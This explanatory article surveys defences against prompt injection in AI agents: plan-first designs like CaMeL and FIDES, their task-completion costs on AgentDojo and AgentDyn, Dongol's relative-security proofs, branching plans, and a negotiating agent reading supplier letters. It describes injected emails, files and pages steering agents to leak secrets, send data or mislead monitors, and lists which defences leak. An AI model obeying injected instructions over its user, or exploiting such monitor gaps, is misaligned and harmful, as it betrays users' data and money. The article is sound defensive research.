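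CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before anything runs. For example, if a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the checker produces the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, and the planner can add a request for approval. This re-planning isn't exposed to attackers, because the new plan depends only on the old plan and the rules. However, it can't respond to anything the agent finds out later.

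### What the protection costs

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how such defenses affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Their system, FIDES, resembles CaMeL but calls the planner again after every step, and it hides untrusted text from the planner by storing it in named variables. They compared it with an ordinary agent that reads everything, with and without policy checks. These checks block most consequential tool calls once an agent has read untrusted text. All the agents used GPT-4o, and the completion rates are for runs without attacks.

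| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |
| Tasks where the right next step depends on what the agent reads | 5% | 10% | 44% | 43% |

In separate runs, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. After Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged, no attacks succeeded against either agent with checks.

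The last row of the table helps explain the losses. If FIDES completed every task except those where the next step depends on what the agent reads, it would score 56% in banking and 57% in Slack, and its actual results are fairly close to those limits. In the workspace and travel settings the limits are 95% and 90%, and much of the shortfall comes from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling hidden variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Better models can recover some of the loss, but they can't choose the right next step from information that the system withholds.

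Many of the banking tasks that fail tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment or update the user's details. Xiang and colleagues give examples from programming. An agent that fixes failing tests can't list its repairs in advance, because each error log determines what it should do next. An agent that fetches sales data may find that the address in its plan no longer works, and if the plan is fixed, it can only keep trying that address.

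CaMeL's results depend heavily on the model that writes the plan. According to figures that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) takes from the CaMeL paper, it completed 74% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini and 1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of 963 attacks succeeded with o4-mini, and none did with Gemini. The comparison doesn't include an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how much the protection reduced task completion.

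Fixed plans probably limit agents more than results on AgentDojo suggest. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of its 97 tasks require a new plan or policy. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that in about 20 tasks the next step depends on the data, but a plan with branches could handle many of those. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduces 60 tasks that all require the agent to plan as it goes. In one, the user asks the agent to check the rating of some shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, buy a different pair for at most $100.

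According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any model. Part of the reason may be that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, which is why *AutoDojo* leaves it out of its own AgentDyn tests. By contrast, in *SecPO* (2026), a Qwen3.6-27B model trained to resist injections completed 43 of the 60 tasks, as many as the same model without that training. The trained model can re-plan freely because it reads everything, but its security depends on the training working against attacks that weren't in its training.

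### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Benchmarks can show that particular attacks fail, but not that every attack will. Dongol aims for proofs, which require an exact definition of what an agent must not do. A rule that private data must never affect what an outsider observes would be too strict, because an assistant's job may include telling people when its user is free.

Dongol's solution is to compare the real agent with a reference agent. Both run the same plan under the same monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call, but the reference agent's model never obeys outside text. An agent leaks a pair of secrets if an attacker can send it something that makes its visible actions differ depending on which of the two secrets the user has. The real agent is relatively secure if

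pairs of secrets the real agent leaks ⊆ pairs of secrets the reference agent leaks

Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, and an injected instruction makes it send the calendar to someone who didn't ask. The assistant still passes the test, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar from the reference agent with a genuine request. The assistant fails if another injection makes it add a password reset code, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

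The main theorem concerns a "fence", a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proved that an agent with such a fence is relatively secure whatever its plan, without assuming that the model resists any attack. The proof does assume that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call, that the attacker can't see refused calls or exact timing, and that neither the secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys.

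Dongol also analysed 25 small example agents and checked the results with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The results show that the order of events often matters more than the type of defence.

| Defence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives up its sending tool before reading outside text | Secure | Injected calls come too late |
| The agent gives up its sending tool after reading outside text | Leaks | An injected call can come first |
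| The agent may send one message and sends it before reading outside text | Secure | It has no message left for an injection to use |
| The agent may send one message and sends it after reading outside text | Leaks | An injection can use the message first |
| The user approves the use of the sending tool | Leaks | An injected call can use the approval |
| The user approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can see timing | Only the approved message can go out |
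| The system marks outside text as untrusted | Leaks | The model may ignore the marks |
| The monitor checks CaMeL-style tags | Secure if refusals are invisible | The monitor blocks private data, including in honest replies |
| The monitor checks such tags, but the plan branches on an answer from the quarantined model | Leaks | The choice of branch can reveal a secret |

In the last case, the agent sends either a 1 or a 0. Neither number is private, so the tags don't block the message. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the user's notes, the attacker can learn something about them from the number. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, which Dongol leaves for future work.

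Relative security tests only for leaks. An injection that makes an agent delete files or pay the wrong bill may reveal nothing to the attacker and so pass the test. A monitor that denies every call also passes but makes the agent useless, so designers have to measure task completion separately. The test doesn't apply to an agent whose model chooses each call as it goes, because there is no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

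### Letting some feedback back in

An agent can take a middle course between a fixed plan and unrestricted reading by limiting how outside text can affect its choice of actions. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model fill in the date, time and participants, and the program creates the event. A malicious email can still cause a false event, but it can't make the planner delete a file.

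A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among three listed tasks carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Narrowing the channel limits the attacker's influence, but by Touchette and Lloyd's bound it also limits the benefit of feedback. A single bit can still do a lot of harm if it determines whether the agent makes a large payment. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their benchmark tests, so the results above don't show how many more tasks such answers would make possible.

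Another approach is to write the branches in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a plan with about 40 branches on average, covering events such as a cookie notice or a failed click. A second model looks at the screen and reports which condition holds. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, the protected version completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts.

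The second figure assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded, so the first is a better guide to ordinary use. Branching plans can also be attacked, because a deceptive page can make the second model report the wrong condition and send the agent down a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues tried to prevent this by comparing the screen with the page's code and by asking another model, but some attacks got past both checks. Writing the plan once used far fewer tokens than calling the planner at every step. It used about twice as many tokens as the unprotected agent, while a FIDES-based version used 30 times as many.

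Xiang and colleagues argue that agents in changing environments will still need to revise their plans, because nobody can list every possible error beforehand. They propose two safeguards but report no experiments on either. In the first, the agent submits each revision in a structured form, such as "replace this data source with that one", to a model that judges whether the user's task justifies it. That model receives the task, the plan and the proposed change, but no raw text from outside. In the second, a model writes a small program before the agent reads a page, for instance one that accepts a revenue figure only from a particular table cell.

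Other systems let the agent choose freely but compare each tool call with an expectation formed earlier. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner that sees only the user's request lists the calls it expects. The system blocks tools that aren't on the list and has a model examine calls whose details differ from those listed. In *ActGuard* (2026), the agent predicts with each action which tools it might use next, and the next check treats an unexpected choice as a warning sign. Predicting only one step ahead leaves more room for re-planning, but the agent makes each prediction after reading outside text from earlier steps, so an attacker may be able to influence the prediction too.

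The agent can also ask its user before departing from the plan. Dongol's results suggest that it should show the user the exact message or payment, since permission to "send an email" also covers an email that the attacker wrote. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so frequent questions may provide little protection. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking more questions at the start, so that the agent can learn what the user means by an "urgent" email before reading any.

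### Reading a counter-offer

A negotiating agent can't treat everything from the other side as an attack. When the supplier writes "we could do 78 if you pay in advance", it is trying to influence the buyer, and the buyer should consider the offer. The offer gives the buyer a reason to change its next action under its own rule, whereas an injected instruction is meant to replace that rule. Software can easily mistake one for the other, and *AgentDyn* reports that some filters removed so many helpful instructions from third parties that agents completed almost no tasks.

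A narrow channel can help here as well. Suppose a quarantined model turns each of the supplier's letters into a form with fields for the price and the payment terms, and an ordinary program then applies the buyer's rule. The program accepts any price up to the buyer's last offer. Otherwise it offers the midpoint between that offer and the supplier's price, capped at €90. If the buyer has offered €80, the program accepts the supplier's price of €78. If hidden text makes the quarantined model report €94 instead, the program offers €87. This is worse for the buyer, but the supplier could have got the same result by openly asking for €94.

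With the form, a dishonest supplier can therefore have no more influence than it could have had by sending an honest-looking letter, much as the malicious file could only pass itself off as an invoice. This holds only if the model reads each supplier's letter separately. Otherwise, one supplier's letter could make the model misreport a competitor's price.

Even a form that is read correctly may contain lies or bluffs. For example, the false claim that a rival buyer has offered €93 would fit in a field for competing bids. Isolation doesn't help against this claim because it isn't an injection. The buyer has to verify it, give it little weight or make a credible commitment not to go above its own limit. The supplier can also exploit the midpoint rule by asking for too much, just as any counterpart that anticipates a feedback policy might exploit that policy.

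The form can also leave out something important. If it had no field for payment terms, the program would accept €78 with no record that the offer required payment in advance. A safer form includes a box for anything that doesn't fit, and when that box is ticked, the agent passes the letter to its user.

The buyer's limit needs protection too, and the basic version of relative security isn't enough. Suppose the buyer's only task is to accept or refuse one final price, and an injection makes it reveal its limit first. For any two possible limits, the supplier could have named a price between them that a buyer with the higher limit would accept and a buyer with the lower limit would refuse. The reference agent can therefore leak the difference between any two limits, so the real agent passes the test, even though the supplier now knows the exact limit instead of only whether it is above or below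 one price. Dongol describes the same problem with an agent that confirms or rejects a guess, and defines a stricter "uniform" test that such agents fail. Agents with the fence pass this test too. For the chair buyer, a simpler precaution is to store the limit in the program that compares prices, so that neither the model that reads the letters nor the one that writes the replies has access to it.
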